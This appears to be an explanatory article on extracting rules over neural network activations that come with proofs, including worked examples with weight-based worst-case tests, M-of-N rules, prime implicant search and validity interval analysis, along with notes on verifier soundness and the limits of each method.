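# Extracting provable if-then rules from neural network activations

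## What a rule over neuron activations claims and what it takes to prove it

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function whose constants are learned from examples. It computes its output through many simple units called neurons. Anyone with access to the network can read every number in the computation, but it is rarely clear from the numbers alone why a certain input leads to a certain output. Rule extraction tries to restate what a trained network computes as if-then rules that a person can read. The field predates the current wave of deep learning. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) reviewed 89 papers and dated the first method to 1988.

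Wurm (2025) argues in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* that it is worth checking whether extracted rules hold, because many extraction methods depend on heuristics and random sampling. A narrower line of work looks for rules about a network's internal activations, each with a proof that it has no exceptions within a stated range of cases.

### Neurons, layers and rules

A neuron takes in several numbers v₁, …, vₚ, multiplies each by a fixed weight, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function f. The number that comes out is the neuron's activation:

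f(w₁v₁ + … + wₚvₚ + b)

A very popular choice of f is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero (Albarghouthi, 2021, *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*). A ReLU neuron is "on" when its activation is above zero and "off" when it is zero. An older choice is the sigmoid, a smooth curve that runs between 0 and 1. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's activations as its inputs. In a classifier, the last layer produces one score per class, and the prediction is the class with the highest score.

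Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, use a network small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden layers (layers between input and output) of two ReLU neurons each. With the letters A and B for the neurons of the first hidden layer, and C and D for those of the second, the whole computation is:

- A = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
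- B = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
- C = max(0, 0.5A − 0.2B)
- D = max(0, −0.5A + 0.1B)

The score for class 1 is C − D and the score for class 2 is D − C, so the network predicts class 1 exactly when C is larger than D.

A rule is a statement of the form "for all x, if the antecedent holds, then the consequent holds". The antecedent is a condition on some neurons, and the consequent is a condition on another neuron or on the output. One rule for the small network is "if A is on and B is off, the network predicts class 1". This is easy to prove because when B is zero, C equals 0.5A, which is positive, and D is zero, so C is larger than D whatever the inputs are. Antecedents can also set thresholds ("A is at least 1") or require that at least M of N listed conditions hold.

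A rule must hold for all x, so a single counterexample, an x that satisfies the antecedent but violates the consequent, makes it false. Albarghouthi gives the example of the function x + 1 and the rule "if x ≤ 0.1, then the result is at most 1". The rule is false because x = 0.1 gives 1.1, even though x = −5 and many other values obey it.

### Perfect on the sample and still false

Here are five inputs to the small network, the same ones that Gopinath and colleagues use to illustrate how to learn rules from data.

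| Input (x₁, x₂) | A | B | C | D | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −1) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 2 |
| (1, −1) | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (4, 3) | 1 | 7 | 0 | 0.2 | 2 |

Suppose the sample had contained only the first four inputs. Neuron A is on for three of them, and the network predicts class 1 all three times. The rule "if A is on, the network predicts class 1" then has a precision of 100%. Precision is the share of sampled inputs satisfying the antecedent that also satisfy the consequent. But the rule is false, because at (4, 3) A is on and the network does not predict class 1. B is 7 at that input, and the rule doesn't take B into account.

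The same thing happens at realistic sizes. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) describes a tool that learns rules from activations and keeps only those without an exception in the training data. On images held back from the learning, the precision of one rule for the handwritten digit 2 fell from 100% to 94.66%. A rule for spotting the mistakes of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, fell to 36.36%; only 21 training images had supported it. The conclusions of these rules also involve whether the network's label was correct, which activations alone cannot fully determine, so the figures mix two kinds of failure, neither of which showed up in the training precision.

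*On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) measures how often rules found by sampling are false, using classifiers made of many small decision trees rather than neural networks. It tests Anchor, a program that explains a prediction by sampling variations of the input. For a pit viper, Anchor returned the rule that an animal with no hair, milk, teeth or fins is a reptile. A toad in the same dataset also fits this description, but the classifier labels it an amphibian. A rule with a guarantee needed six conditions: no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail. On two of the five datasets, more than 99% of Anchor's rules had an exception somewhere among the possible inputs, and on two others more than 80% did.

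None of this means that Anchor malfunctioned. *MAnchors* (2025) describes the program's goal as finding the most widely applicable rule whose precision reaches a chosen threshold with a chosen probability. A rule can meet that standard and still have many exceptions. Gopinath and colleagues offer a similar probabilistic standard as a fallback for networks too large for a formal proof. By contrast, a rule counts as certain when there is a proof that it has no exceptions within a stated domain.

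### The domain of a guarantee

The domain of a guarantee is the set of cases that the proof covers. For rules over activations, three domains are in common use.

The widest domain a rule can cover is every combination of values that the activation functions of a layer's neurons allow, whether or not any input produces it. A ReLU neuron can take any value from zero upwards, and a sigmoid neuron any value between 0 and 1. Thrun's *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* equates the sigmoid interval with "maximum ignorance" about a neuron. A smaller domain contains only the reachable activations, which are the combinations that at least one permitted input produces. The third option is a box around data, which contains every combination in which each neuron's activation lies between the lowest and highest values recorded for it when the network runs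 on a set of examples.

In the small network, the rule "if C is on, the network predicts class 1" is false over all activation values but certain over the reachable activations. One exception is C = 1 and D = 2, where the network predicts class 2, but no input produces that pair. C is on only when A is above 0.4B, D is on only when A is below 0.2B, and B is never negative, so C and D are never on together. Whenever C is on, D is therefore zero and the prediction is class 1. Adding "and D is off" to the antecedent makes the rule certain over both domains.

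A proof does carry over in the opposite direction, from activations to inputs. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* that every input produces some combination of activations at the layer in question, so if no combination leads to the forbidden output, no input does. The proof then only has to cover the part of the network after that layer. The drawback is that false alarms like C = 1, D = 2 block a proof without showing that the rule fails on any real input.

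ReLU networks in general also have unreachable combinations. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) divides the input space into linear regions, within which no neuron switches between on and off. Each region has its own on/off pattern, but some patterns match no region, so no input can produce them. Cheng and colleagues prove that a prover can use any set guaranteed to contain all the reachable activations, even if it also contains unreachable ones. Calculating bounds layer by layer can supply such a set, but if the set is much too large, the false alarms return.

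A box around data may not contain all reachable activations. In the table, A is on for three of the first four inputs, and for those three A lies between 1 and 2 and B between 0 and 1. Inside that box, C is at least 0.5 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.3, and D is always zero. The false rule from before, "if A is on, the network predicts class 1", can therefore be proved inside the box. The proof is correct, but it doesn't apply to the input (4, 3), which puts B at 7, far outside the box.

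Cheng and colleagues give reasons to accept this limitation. They studied a network developed by Audi that reads camera images and computes the next point a car should steer towards. They report that verification over all possible pixel values always produces counterexamples, such as images without any texture, that experts reject because they are so unlike what a camera records. With activation limits taken from recordings on a stretch of the German A9 motorway, they proved that the network never suggests steering far left when the road bends right, but they could not prove that it never suggests steering straight ahead there. The successful proof assumes that a second trained network correctly decides which images show a road bending right. It also holds only while the activations stay inside the recorded limits, so Cheng and colleagues want a monitor to check this while the car is driving.

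The guarantee depends on the monitor's settings. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) states that the safety result holds for an input only if every monitored activation is between its recorded minimum and maximum. The survey also describes monitors that tolerate, say, two neurons out of range. This may reduce nuisance warnings, but the proof does not cover an input with two neurons out of range.

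### What a proof delivers

A verifier is a program that proves a property of a network over a whole region of inputs, finds a counterexample, or returns "unknown". *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) states the two standard requirements for a verifier. It is sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true property as true. A sound test for rules therefore never accepts a false rule, and a complete test accepts every true one.

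Testing a rule on a sample and accepting it if no exception turns up is complete in this sense, because a true rule always passes. The test is not sound, since the false rule "if A is on, the network predicts class 1" also passed. To be certain of a rule, we need a method that is sound, even if it is incomplete. The methods in the survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) are all sound, but only some are complete. When an incomplete method fails to prove a rule, the rule may still be true.

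Like precision, coverage and fidelity measure how good a set of rules is. Coverage is the share of inputs to which at least one rule applies, measured by count in a dataset or by volume of the input space. Fidelity is how often the rules agree with the network, as opposed to accuracy, which is how often they agree with the true labels. In *From MLPs to Logic*, Alsowail, Ho and Mackie compute fidelity as the proportion of instances on which a network and the decision tree that imitates it make the same prediction.

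A proved rule has 100% precision within its domain, because every sample there that satisfies the antecedent also satisfies the consequent. No new data from that domain can lower this figure. If the rule predicts the network's output, the proof also guarantees 100% fidelity on the inputs the rule covers.

Proving a rule does not show how many inputs it covers. The rule "if C and D are both on, the network predicts class 2" holds for all reachable activations only because no input turns both neurons on, so it covers no inputs. Usually, proved rules cover some of the input space but not all of it. Thrun used a method that proves each rule to extract 10,000 rules from a network that models a robot arm, and together they covered 84.4% of the input space by volume. The rules gave no answer for the rest, so proving every rule does not guarantee high fidelity over all inputs.

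A proof also does not show that the network is right. If a network mislabels a whole region of inputs, a proven rule about that region reproduces the mistake. Accuracy and fidelity to the network can change independently, which is easy to overlook when a paper reports only one of them. Alsowail and colleagues extracted 14 rules for diagnosing breast cancer and found that deleting three of them raised accuracy from 0.89 to 0.92, compared with 0.94 for the original network. This improvement does not establish that the shorter list describes the network better. They warn against reading their rules as an exact account of the network, because the rules come from a decision tree that imitates it.

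Papers use the same terms for different properties. In the review by El Mekkaoui and colleagues, "completeness" means coverage, the proportion of examples that the rules cover, which is unrelated to the completeness of a verifier. Wurm avoids both "fidelity" and "completeness" for properties of rule sets because other authors often use the words for agreement with training data instead of agreement with the network. Wurm describes an ideal rule set as one that is always correct about the network, determines the output for every input, is small, and can be found by an efficient algorithm. Proving the individual rules establishes only that they are correct about the network.

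The network in a proof also differs slightly from the one that runs on a computer. Proofs normally treat activations as exact real numbers, while computers round, and the rounded result depends on the order of operations. In one common number format, with rounding downwards, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Szász and colleagues built networks that use such differences to change their behaviour in a particular computing environment, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results for these networks. A network that wasn't designed to do this is unlikely to behave this way. But a proven rule is strictly a theorem about the exact function, so a rule that holds there by a very small margin could fail on the computer.

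### Three families of methods

Surveys usually sort extraction methods by how far they look inside the network, a scheme that El Mekkaoui and colleagues trace to 1995. Decompositional methods read the weights and activations, find rules for each hidden and output neuron, and combine these into rules from inputs to outputs. Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box and only query it. The standard example is TREPAN, from *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995), which grows a decision tree from a network's answers. Eclectic methods mix the two, examining the inner neurons but stating rules directly between inputs and outputs. These labels don't reliably show which rules have proofs. *Rule Extraction Algorithm for Deep Neural Networks* (Hailesilassie, 2016) classifies Thrun's method as pedagogical, presumably because its rules connect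 the inputs and outputs of the whole network, yet its proofs come from calculations with the weights. Queries alone could not have produced those proofs, because finitely many answers from a black box leave infinitely many real-valued inputs unchecked, any of which could be an exception.

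## Testing a rule for one neuron from its weights

The simplest rules over activations connect a neuron to the neurons that feed directly into it, as in "if n1 and n2 are on, this neuron fires". A single sum can prove such a rule. Raising an input always raises the neuron's weighted sum if the input's weight is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative, so it is easy to find the input values that meet the rule's conditions and give the lowest sum. If the neuron fires even at those values, the rule has no exceptions.

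### The worst-case test

Let each input vᵢ range from a lower limit lᵢ to an upper limit uᵢ. For inputs in the antecedent, the rule sets these limits. All other inputs keep their full range. The smallest sum the neuron can then reach is

S_min = b + Σ wᵢlᵢ (over inputs with wᵢ > 0) + Σ wᵢuᵢ (over inputs with wᵢ < 0)

The rule is certain if S_min is above the firing threshold. Swapping lᵢ and uᵢ gives the largest possible sum, and the neuron provably stays off if that sum does not exceed the threshold.

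An example neuron has four inputs, n1 to n4, each between 0 and 1. The weights are 5, 3, −2 and 1, the bias is −4, and the neuron fires when the weighted sum of its inputs plus the bias is above 0. For now, "on" means exactly 1 and "off" means exactly 0.

| Antecedent | Worst values (n1, n2, n3, n4) | Smallest sum | Certain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| n1 on | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 5 − 2 − 4 = −1 | no |
| n1 and n2 on | (1, 1, 1, 0) | 5 + 3 − 2 − 4 = 2 | yes |
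| n1 on, n3 off | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 5 − 4 = 1 | yes |

When a rule fails the test, the worst values are a counterexample, so the test is sound and complete over all activation values. It is still sound over the reachable activations, but not complete, because dependence between the inputs can make the worst combination unreachable.

A shortcut for testing many rules on the same neuron starts from its lowest possible sum, which is −6 (n3 on, the others off). Turning n1 on adds 5, turning n2 on adds 3, turning n3 off adds 2 and turning n4 on adds 1. A rule is certain if the gains from its conditions add up to more than 6. "n1 and n2 on" gains 8 and "n1 on, n3 off" gains 7, so both are certain. "n1 and n4 on" and "n2 and n4 on, n3 off" each gain exactly 6, which is not enough.

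The rule "n1, n2 and n4 on" is also certain, but its condition on n4 is unnecessary. A prime implicant is a certain rule that stops being certain if any one of its conditions is dropped. This neuron has exactly two prime implicants for firing, "n1 and n2 on" and "n1 on, n3 off". If every input is either on or off, there are 16 input patterns, and the neuron fires on 6 of them. Each rule applies to 4 patterns and they share 2, so together they cover all 6 and completely describe when this neuron fires.

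### When "on" is only nearly 1

A sigmoid neuron never outputs exactly 0 or 1, so rules about its activations need some tolerance. Let "on" mean at least 0.8 and "off" at most 0.2. The smallest sum for "n1 and n2 on" is now 5 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.8 − 2 − 4 = 0.4, so the rule is still certain. For "n1 on, n3 off", the smallest sum is 5 × 0.8 − 2 × 0.2 − 4 = −0.4, so that rule is now false.

The tolerance a rule allows depends on its margin, the amount by which the smallest sum exceeds the threshold when on and off are exact. If activations can differ from their exact values by up to t, the smallest sum drops by t times the total absolute value of the weights in the antecedent. "n1 and n2 on" has a margin of 2 and absolute weights that total 8, so it holds for any t below 0.25. "n1 on, n3 off" has a margin of 1 and absolute weights that total 7, so it fails once t reaches about 0.14.

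Adding a condition can make an uncertain rule certain. With the 0.8 and 0.2 limits, the rule "n1 and n4 on, n3 off" has a smallest sum of 0.4 and is certain. But no certain rule can now cover the pattern in which only n1 is on, because the neuron fires in some cases of that pattern and not in others. Much more coverage is lost when activations between 0.2 and 0.8 also count. If all four inputs vary freely between 0 and 1, the neuron fires on about 40% of the input space by volume, while the two remaining rules cover less than 5%. Rules with several thresholds per input could cover more, but the list would be longer.

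The consequent has the same problem, because a sum just above 0 makes a standard sigmoid neuron output just over 0.5, which does not count as "on" for a rule in the next layer. To guarantee an output of at least 0.8, the sum must reach about 1.39. When n1 and n2 are on, the sum can be as low as 0.4, which gives an output of only 0.60. A steeper sigmoid that first multiplies the sum by 5 would output 0.88.

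### Searching for rules with subsets of the weights

Testing one rule takes a single pass over the weights, but there are many rules to test. Each input can be required to be on, required to be off, or left out, so n inputs give 3ⁿ possible antecedents. If activations are never negative, requiring an input with a positive weight to be off, or one with a negative weight to be on, cannot help the neuron fire. That leaves two options per input and 2ⁿ antecedents, or 16 instead of 81 in the example.

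Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, credit this reduction to Fu, whose 1991 algorithm was an early method for extracting rules from individual neurons. They group it with a 1988 method by Saito and Nakano as "subset" algorithms, which look for sets of incoming weights whose sum is large enough to make a neuron fire whatever its other inputs are. The simplest version tests single inputs, then pairs, then larger sets, and finally deletes any rule that a more general one covers.

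A complete search of this kind would find every prime implicant, but the number of sets doubles with each additional input. Saito and Nakano therefore limited the number of conditions per rule. Towell and Shavlik object that some problems need long rules. In one of their tasks, even the lowest safe limit could have required examining more than 100,000 sets.

For comparison with their main method, they wrote their own subset algorithm, called Subset, which limits the number of rules instead. For each neuron, it first looks for sets of positively weighted inputs whose total weight exceeds the size of the bias. For each of these sets, it then looks for the smallest sets of negatively weighted inputs that could cancel the surplus, and adds the condition that none of these negative sets has all its inputs on. In the four-input example, n1 alone contributes 5 against a bias of −4, leaving a surplus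 of 1. Since n3 can subtract 2, the rule must also require n3 to be off. Together, n1 and n2 leave a surplus of 4, which n3 cannot cancel, so that rule needs no condition on n3.

Subset stops after a fixed number of sets in both steps. If it misses a positive set, the rules cover fewer cases, but the rules it does find can still be certain. If it misses a negative set, a rule lacks a condition it needs and has exceptions. So a rule is certain only if the second step finished, even though the search is based on the worst-case test.

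### What the early methods assumed about activations

Towell and Shavlik assume that every neuron in a trained network has an activation close to 0 or 1, and they note that most extraction methods of the time did the same. This assumption turns each neuron into a yes-or-no function and lets the search use only the weights. In their experiments the network's inputs are exactly 0 or 1, so the assumption only matters for the hidden and output neurons. They consider the assumption a mild restriction because a small change to the sigmoid makes it behave almost like a step function.

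How mild it is depends on the margins. A program called KBANN builds their initial networks from hand-written rules, as Guillame-Bert describes in a thesis at Imperial College. A condition that must be true gets the weight W, a condition that must be false gets −W, and the bias is −(n − ½)W, where n is the number of conditions that must be true. When all the conditions hold exactly, the sum is W/2. For a rule with k conditions, the neuron is only certain to fire if every activation is within 1/(2k) of its ideal value. With five conditions, "on" must be above 0.9 and "off" below 0.1.

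KBANN also adds many connections with weights near zero, so that training can pick up patterns missing from the original rules. Each has little effect, but fifty of them with a weight of −W/100 would use up the whole margin. Towell and Shavlik say the combined effect of such small weights is the usual reason extracted rules disagree with the network. They acknowledge that their rules can miss cases in which a neuron fires and can predict that it fires when it does not.

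### M-of-N rules

Many of the rules that Subset found were variations of each other. In one of Towell and Shavlik's examples, inputs B, C and D have the same weight, and E has the opposite weight. Subset needs four rules to describe when neuron A fires, but one rule can replace them: A fires if at least 3 of the 4 conditions "B on", "C on", "D on" and "E off" hold. This is an M-of-N rule, which applies when at least M of N listed conditions hold. If M equals N, all the conditions must hold, and if M is 1, any one of them is enough.

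The worst-case test also works for M-of-N rules. It assumes that only the M conditions with the smallest gains hold and that all other inputs take their worst values. In the four-input example, the rule "at least 2 of: n1 on, n2 on, n3 off" fails because "n2 on" and "n3 off" together gain only 5 and the neuron needs more than 6. M-of-N rules work best when the listed inputs have similar weights, because then it matters little which M conditions hold.

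Towell and Shavlik's second method, MofN, makes the weights similar by changing the network. It has six steps:

1. Group the incoming weights of each neuron by size.
2. Replace every weight with the average of its group.
3. Delete groups that do not affect whether the neuron fires.
4. Retrain the biases with the weights frozen, using a steeper sigmoid.
5. Write each neuron as a rule with weighted conditions and a threshold.
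6. Where possible, replace the weighted rule with plain M-of-N rules.

In one of their examples, a neuron has four incoming weights of about 1.1 and three of about 6.1. Two of the large weights are enough to make it fire. One large weight plus all four small ones total only 10.5, which is not enough, so the small weights never matter. The method deletes them, leaving the rule "at least 2 of the 3". This deletion is provably safe, apart from the slight change caused by averaging the weights.

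The last step is also exact. Towell and Shavlik start from a neuron A that fires when 5.1 times the number of true conditions among B, C, D and E, plus 3.5 times the number among X, Y and Z, exceeds 10. Three combinations are enough to exceed 10: any two of B, C, D and E (10.2), any one of those four with any two of X, Y and Z (12.1), or X, Y and Z together (10.5). Each combination becomes a rule. If this step would need more than five rules, the method keeps the weighted version.

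Other steps alter the network, so the resulting rules can be exact for the altered network without being certain for the original. Averaging changes the weights, and retraining changes the biases. Besides making provable deletions, step 3 removes any group whose absence never changes whether the neuron is active on the training examples that the network needs to classify correctly, a test that covers only a sample of inputs.

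Towell and Shavlik tested both methods on two problems from molecular biology. The first was recognising promoters, short stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins, using 106 examples. The second was finding splice junctions, the boundaries between the parts of a DNA sequence that cells keep and the parts they cut out, using 1,000 examples. On the training examples, MofN's rules agreed with the network 99% of the time for promoters and 93% for splice junctions. Subset's rules agreed 87% and 86% of the time, even though Subset produced far more of them, 322 for promoters and 364 for splice junctions. MofN produced fewer rules than the hand-written sets the networks started from.

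On new examples, MofN's rules were about as accurate as the networks, with no statistically significant difference on either problem, while Subset's rules were clearly less accurate. On splice junctions, MofN's rules agreed with the network in 95% of the cases it classified correctly, but in only 31% of those it got wrong. Because the rules usually don't reproduce the network's mistakes, they are of limited use for explaining them. The results support M-of-N rules as a compact format, which later researchers also tried on deep networks, but they measure the rules' fidelity without proving it.

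### Using an ordering to keep the rules sound

Garcez, Broda and Gabbay (2001), in *Symbolic knowledge extraction from trained neural networks*, required the extraction itself to be sound. Their method puts the network's possible inputs in a partial order, in which some pairs of inputs have no ranking, and uses this order to skip most of the inputs.

Ordering the four-input neuron's on/off patterns reduces the evaluations needed from 16 to 4. One pattern is more favourable than another if every input is at least as good for firing, meaning that n1, n2 and n4 are on wherever the other pattern has them on, and n3 is off wherever the other has it off. If a pattern makes the neuron fire, so does every more favourable one, and if it does not, neither does any less favourable one. The neuron fires with only n1 on, so it fires for all four patterns with n1 on and n3 off. With only n2 and n4 on,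 the sum is 0 and the neuron does not fire, so it does not fire for any of the eight patterns with n1 off. Two more well-chosen evaluations settle the remaining four patterns.

The least favourable patterns that still make the neuron fire correspond to its prime implicants. The pattern with only n1 on gives "n1 on, n3 off", and the pattern with n1, n2 and n3 on gives "n1 and n2 on".

Such an ordering exists for any single neuron because each input pushes the sum in only one direction. In a whole network, however, an input can push the output up through one hidden neuron and down through another. Garcez and colleagues prove that their algorithm is sound and complete for a class of networks they call regular. Because other networks always contain regular parts, the researchers extract rules from each part separately and then combine them in a way that preserves soundness. They claim completeness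 only for regular networks, so the list of rules for other networks may leave out true ones.

The algorithm produces nonmonotonic rules, whose conclusions may have to be withdrawn when more facts become known. According to Guillame-Bert, it treats a neuron as true when its value exceeds a fixed parameter. This is closer to defining "on" as at least 0.8 than to Towell and Shavlik's assumption that every activation is almost exactly 0 or 1. The worst-case test therefore has to set a true input to the cut-off instead of 1, which can make a rule fail, as the example showed.

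For on/off inputs, Guillame-Bert describes a 2005 method by Lehmann, Bader and Hitzler that produces a sound and complete set of rules without looking at the weights. It runs the network on every possible input pattern, writes one rule for each pattern and output, and then shortens the rules. Queries are enough for a proof here because the number of patterns is finite. But that number doubles with each added input, so the method is limited to small networks.

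### Listing prime implicants until time runs out

For neurons with many inputs, a complete list of rules may be infeasible to compute with any search method. *On Bounding the Behavior of a Neuron* (Borowski and Choi, 2023) studies neurons whose inputs and output are all 0 or 1. Such a neuron is a Boolean function, which assigns 0 or 1 to every combination of inputs. Converting it into a form that makes questions about it easy to answer is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Even deciding whether a neuron outputs 1 more often than 0 is NP-hard.

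This makes it hard to describe everything the neuron does, but it does not slow the worst-case test of a single rule. Borowski and Choi build on an earlier proof that the prime implicants of such a neuron can be listed with polynomial delay, meaning that the time between one prime implicant and the next grows no faster than a polynomial in the number of inputs. The whole list may still be exponentially long, but a program can stop at any time and keep the rules it has found, all of which are certain.

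Their search starts with the gap between the smallest possible sum and the threshold. To find the shortest certain rule, fix the input with the largest weight at its helpful value, then the next largest, until the gap closes. To find the others, the search repeatedly splits the input space on the largest remaining weight, and always continues with the branch that needs the fewest further conditions. It stops splitting a branch as soon as the neuron always fires there or never does. For the four-input neuron, this gives four branches:

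- **n1 off:** the largest sum is 3 + 1 − 4 = 0, so the neuron never fires (8 patterns).
- **n1 and n2 on:** the smallest sum is 2, so it always fires (4 patterns).
- **n1 on, n2 off, n3 off:** the smallest sum is 1, so it always fires (2 patterns).
- **n1 on, n2 off, n3 on:** the largest sum is 5 − 2 + 1 − 4 = 0, so it never fires (2 patterns).

The condition "n2 off" in the third branch does not help the neuron fire, so removing it leaves a rule that is still certain, the prime implicant "n1 on, n3 off". The branches also give bounds before the search ends. Once the search has settled the branches "n1 off" and "n1 and n2 on", the neuron must fire on at least 4 patterns and at most 8. Borowski and Choi call the set of patterns known to make the neuron fire an inner bound, and the set not yet excluded an outer bound. When the search is complete, both bounds contain the same 6 patterns.

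The paper's neurons also fire when the sum exactly equals the threshold, which affects some rules. Under that convention, the example neuron would fire on 8 patterns instead of 6 and have four prime implicants instead of two. The paper's formal condition for "always fails" mistakenly allows the largest sum to equal the threshold, where such a neuron would fire. A later passage correctly requires the largest sum to be strictly below the threshold.

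The larger of the two case studies uses MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with each image reduced to 784 black or white pixels. One neuron was trained for each of the 45 pairs of digits. The neuron that separates 0 from 1 fires on about 4.57 × 10²³⁵ of the roughly 10²³⁶ possible images. For this neuron, the new search narrowed the distance between the bounds to 5% of the input space after 65,176 implicants. A depth-first search, which follows each branch to its end before trying another, needed 176,219 when it also tried the largest weights first, and 873,228 when it took the pixels in their natural order. Across all 45 pairs, these two alternatives needed on average 2.74 and 51.11 times as many implicants as the new search. The new search's drawback is its memory use, because its list of unexplored branches can become exponentially long.

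These numbers are small for a neuron with 784 inputs. Borowski and Choi's training method probably helped, because it included a penalty that pushes many weights to exactly zero, and a pixel with zero weight never appears in a prime implicant. The coverage figure counts all possible black-and-white images equally, and almost all of them look like random noise, so the rules found so far may not cover 95% of real handwritten digits even if they settle 95% of all possible images.

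Individual rules can still be informative. In one image of a 4, three white pixels at the left and right and three black pixels near the top are enough for the neuron that separates 4s from 8s to classify the image as a 4, whatever the other 778 pixels are. For one image of an 8, three pixels are enough. Borowski and Choi conclude that the neuron detects a horizontal stroke at the sides and an open or closed loop at the top. With this simple pattern, it classifies 92.88% of the training images correctly. They also show a 4 and an 8 that the neuron mislabels because the digits do not fit the pattern.

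In the other case study, the neuron predicts the party of the 435 members of the US House of Representatives from 16 votes in 1984, with 97.70% accuracy. The search covered 95% of the possible voting records with 406 implicants, compared with 893 and 3,384 for the two alternatives. A complete description took 1,243 implicants for one party and 1,193 for the other. The shortest rules that guarantee the label "Democrat" need three votes, and the shortest for "Republican" need five. One of the three-vote rules requires a yes to a budget with higher taxes and lower military spending, a no to a freeze on physicians' fees, and a no to a tax deduction for educational expenses.

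Later work replaces the list of rules with a more compact structure. Boyce and Choi (2025), in *Anytime Compilation of Binary Neurons to OBDDS*, use ordered binary decision diagrams, which are flow charts that test the inputs in a fixed order and let different paths share later tests. An abstract from the same university, *Compilation of Binary Neurons to OBDDs* (2025), describes an algorithm that produces such diagrams as inner and outer bounds and tightens them as it runs. The algorithm handles neurons with over a thousand inputs, compared with dozens for other programs of this kind. Kennedy, Kindo and Choi (2023), in *On Training Neurons with Bounded Compilations*, instead constrain training so that the neuron's diagram stays small.

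Extending this from one neuron to a network is harder. *Towards Bounding the Behaviour of Neural Networks* (2026) takes an image-recognition network with 67 neurons, lists typical images that activate each neuron, and combines them into pictures of what the network responds to. In the preliminary results, these pictures show recognisable patterns, but they are not rules proven for the whole network.

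## Validity interval analysis: testing a rule through several layers

Inside a network, the one-neuron test is often too conservative. Neurons in the same layer calculate their activations from the same earlier values, so the worst combination of activations may never occur.

Suppose two inputs of the four-input neuron (weights 5, 3, −2 and 1, bias −4) depend on the same number x between 0 and 1, with n1 = x and n3 = 1 − x, while n2 and n4 stay free. For the rule "if n1 is at least 0.9, the neuron fires", the one-neuron test sets n1 to 0.9 and n3 to 1. The sum is then 4.5 − 2 − 4 = −1.5, so the rule fails the test. But when n1 is at least 0.9, n3 is at most 0.1. The smallest sum that can occur is therefore 4.5 − 0.2 − 4 = 0.3, so the rule holds for all reachable activations.

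Thrun developed a method that finds such dependencies by passing limits back and forth between layers. It is called validity interval analysis.

### Proof by contradiction with intervals

The method assumes that the rule has an exception and tries to show that this is impossible:

1. Give every input and every neuron an interval of allowed values. The antecedent sets the intervals of the neurons it mentions, and all others keep their full range.
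2. Add the opposite of the consequent as one more interval. If the rule concludes that a neuron fires, require its weighted sum to be at most 0.
3. Forward phase: for each neuron in a layer, calculate the smallest and largest weighted sum that the current intervals allow, and narrow the neuron's interval accordingly.
4. Backward phase: for each neuron in the layer before, calculate the smallest and largest activation that fits the intervals of the later layer, and narrow again.
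5. Repeat this for every pair of neighbouring layers until an interval is empty or nothing changes.

An empty interval means no activations satisfy the antecedent while violating the consequent, which proves the rule. The method is sound because each step discards only values that cannot occur under the current limits.

Steps 3 and 4 use linear programming, a standard technique for finding the smallest or largest value of a weighted sum, given limits on other weighted sums of the same variables. Activation functions are not linear, so Thrun first translates each limit on an activation into a limit on the sum that produces it. This works for any activation function that never decreases as the sum grows.

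Here are the intervals for the example. Those of n2 and n4 stay at 0 to 1 throughout.

| Step | x | n1 | n3 | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 to 1 | 0.9 to 1 | 0 to 1 | at most 0 |
| First layer, forward | 0 to 1 | 0.9 to 1 | 0 to 0.1 | at most 0 |
| First layer, backward | 0.9 to 1 | 0.9 to 1 | 0 to 0.1 | at most 0 |
| Second layer, forward | 0.9 to 1 | 0.9 to 1 | 0 to 0.1 | at least 0.3 and at most 0 |

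The first step already narrows n3, because the linear program allows only values of x that also keep n1 in its interval. In the last row, the sum would have to be at least 0.3 and at most 0, and this contradiction proves the rule.

Some proofs need the backward phase. For example, with n1 and n3 as before, a neuron that fires when n1 + n3 is above 0.5 always fires, because n1 + n3 is always 1. The forward phase alone cannot prove this, because separate intervals for n1 and n3 allow a sum of 0. The proof instead starts by assuming that the sum is at most 0.5, which means n1 and n3 are each at most 0.5. The limit on n1 makes x at most 0.5, and the limit on n3 makes x at least 0.5. Only x = 0.5 remains, but there the sum is 1, which contradicts the assumption.

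If no interval becomes empty, the rule may be false or the method may be too weak to prove it. For the rule "if n1 is at least 0.8, the neuron fires", the interval of n1 settles at 0.8 to 0.88. This rule is false, since the sum is −0.4 when x is 0.8 and n2 and n4 are both 0. But exceptions exist only up to about x = 0.857, so the final interval is still slightly too wide.

Thrun's own rules predict a class from intervals on the inputs. The same procedure can also test rules about hidden neurons, as in the example, because every neuron has an interval.

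### Two ways to search for rules

Validity interval analysis only tests rules, so something else has to propose them. Thrun describes two searches.

One way to search for rules starts from a single example, whose exact input values form a rule that is trivially true because it covers only that example. The search then widens the intervals a little at a time and tests the rule after each change. In the four-input example, it could start with n1 at 1 and both n2 and n4 at 0.5. The intervals for n2 and n4 can grow to their full range, so those conditions disappear. The search then lowers the limit on n1 in steps of 0.05. The test succeeds down to 0.9 but fails at 0.85, so the result is the rule proved above.

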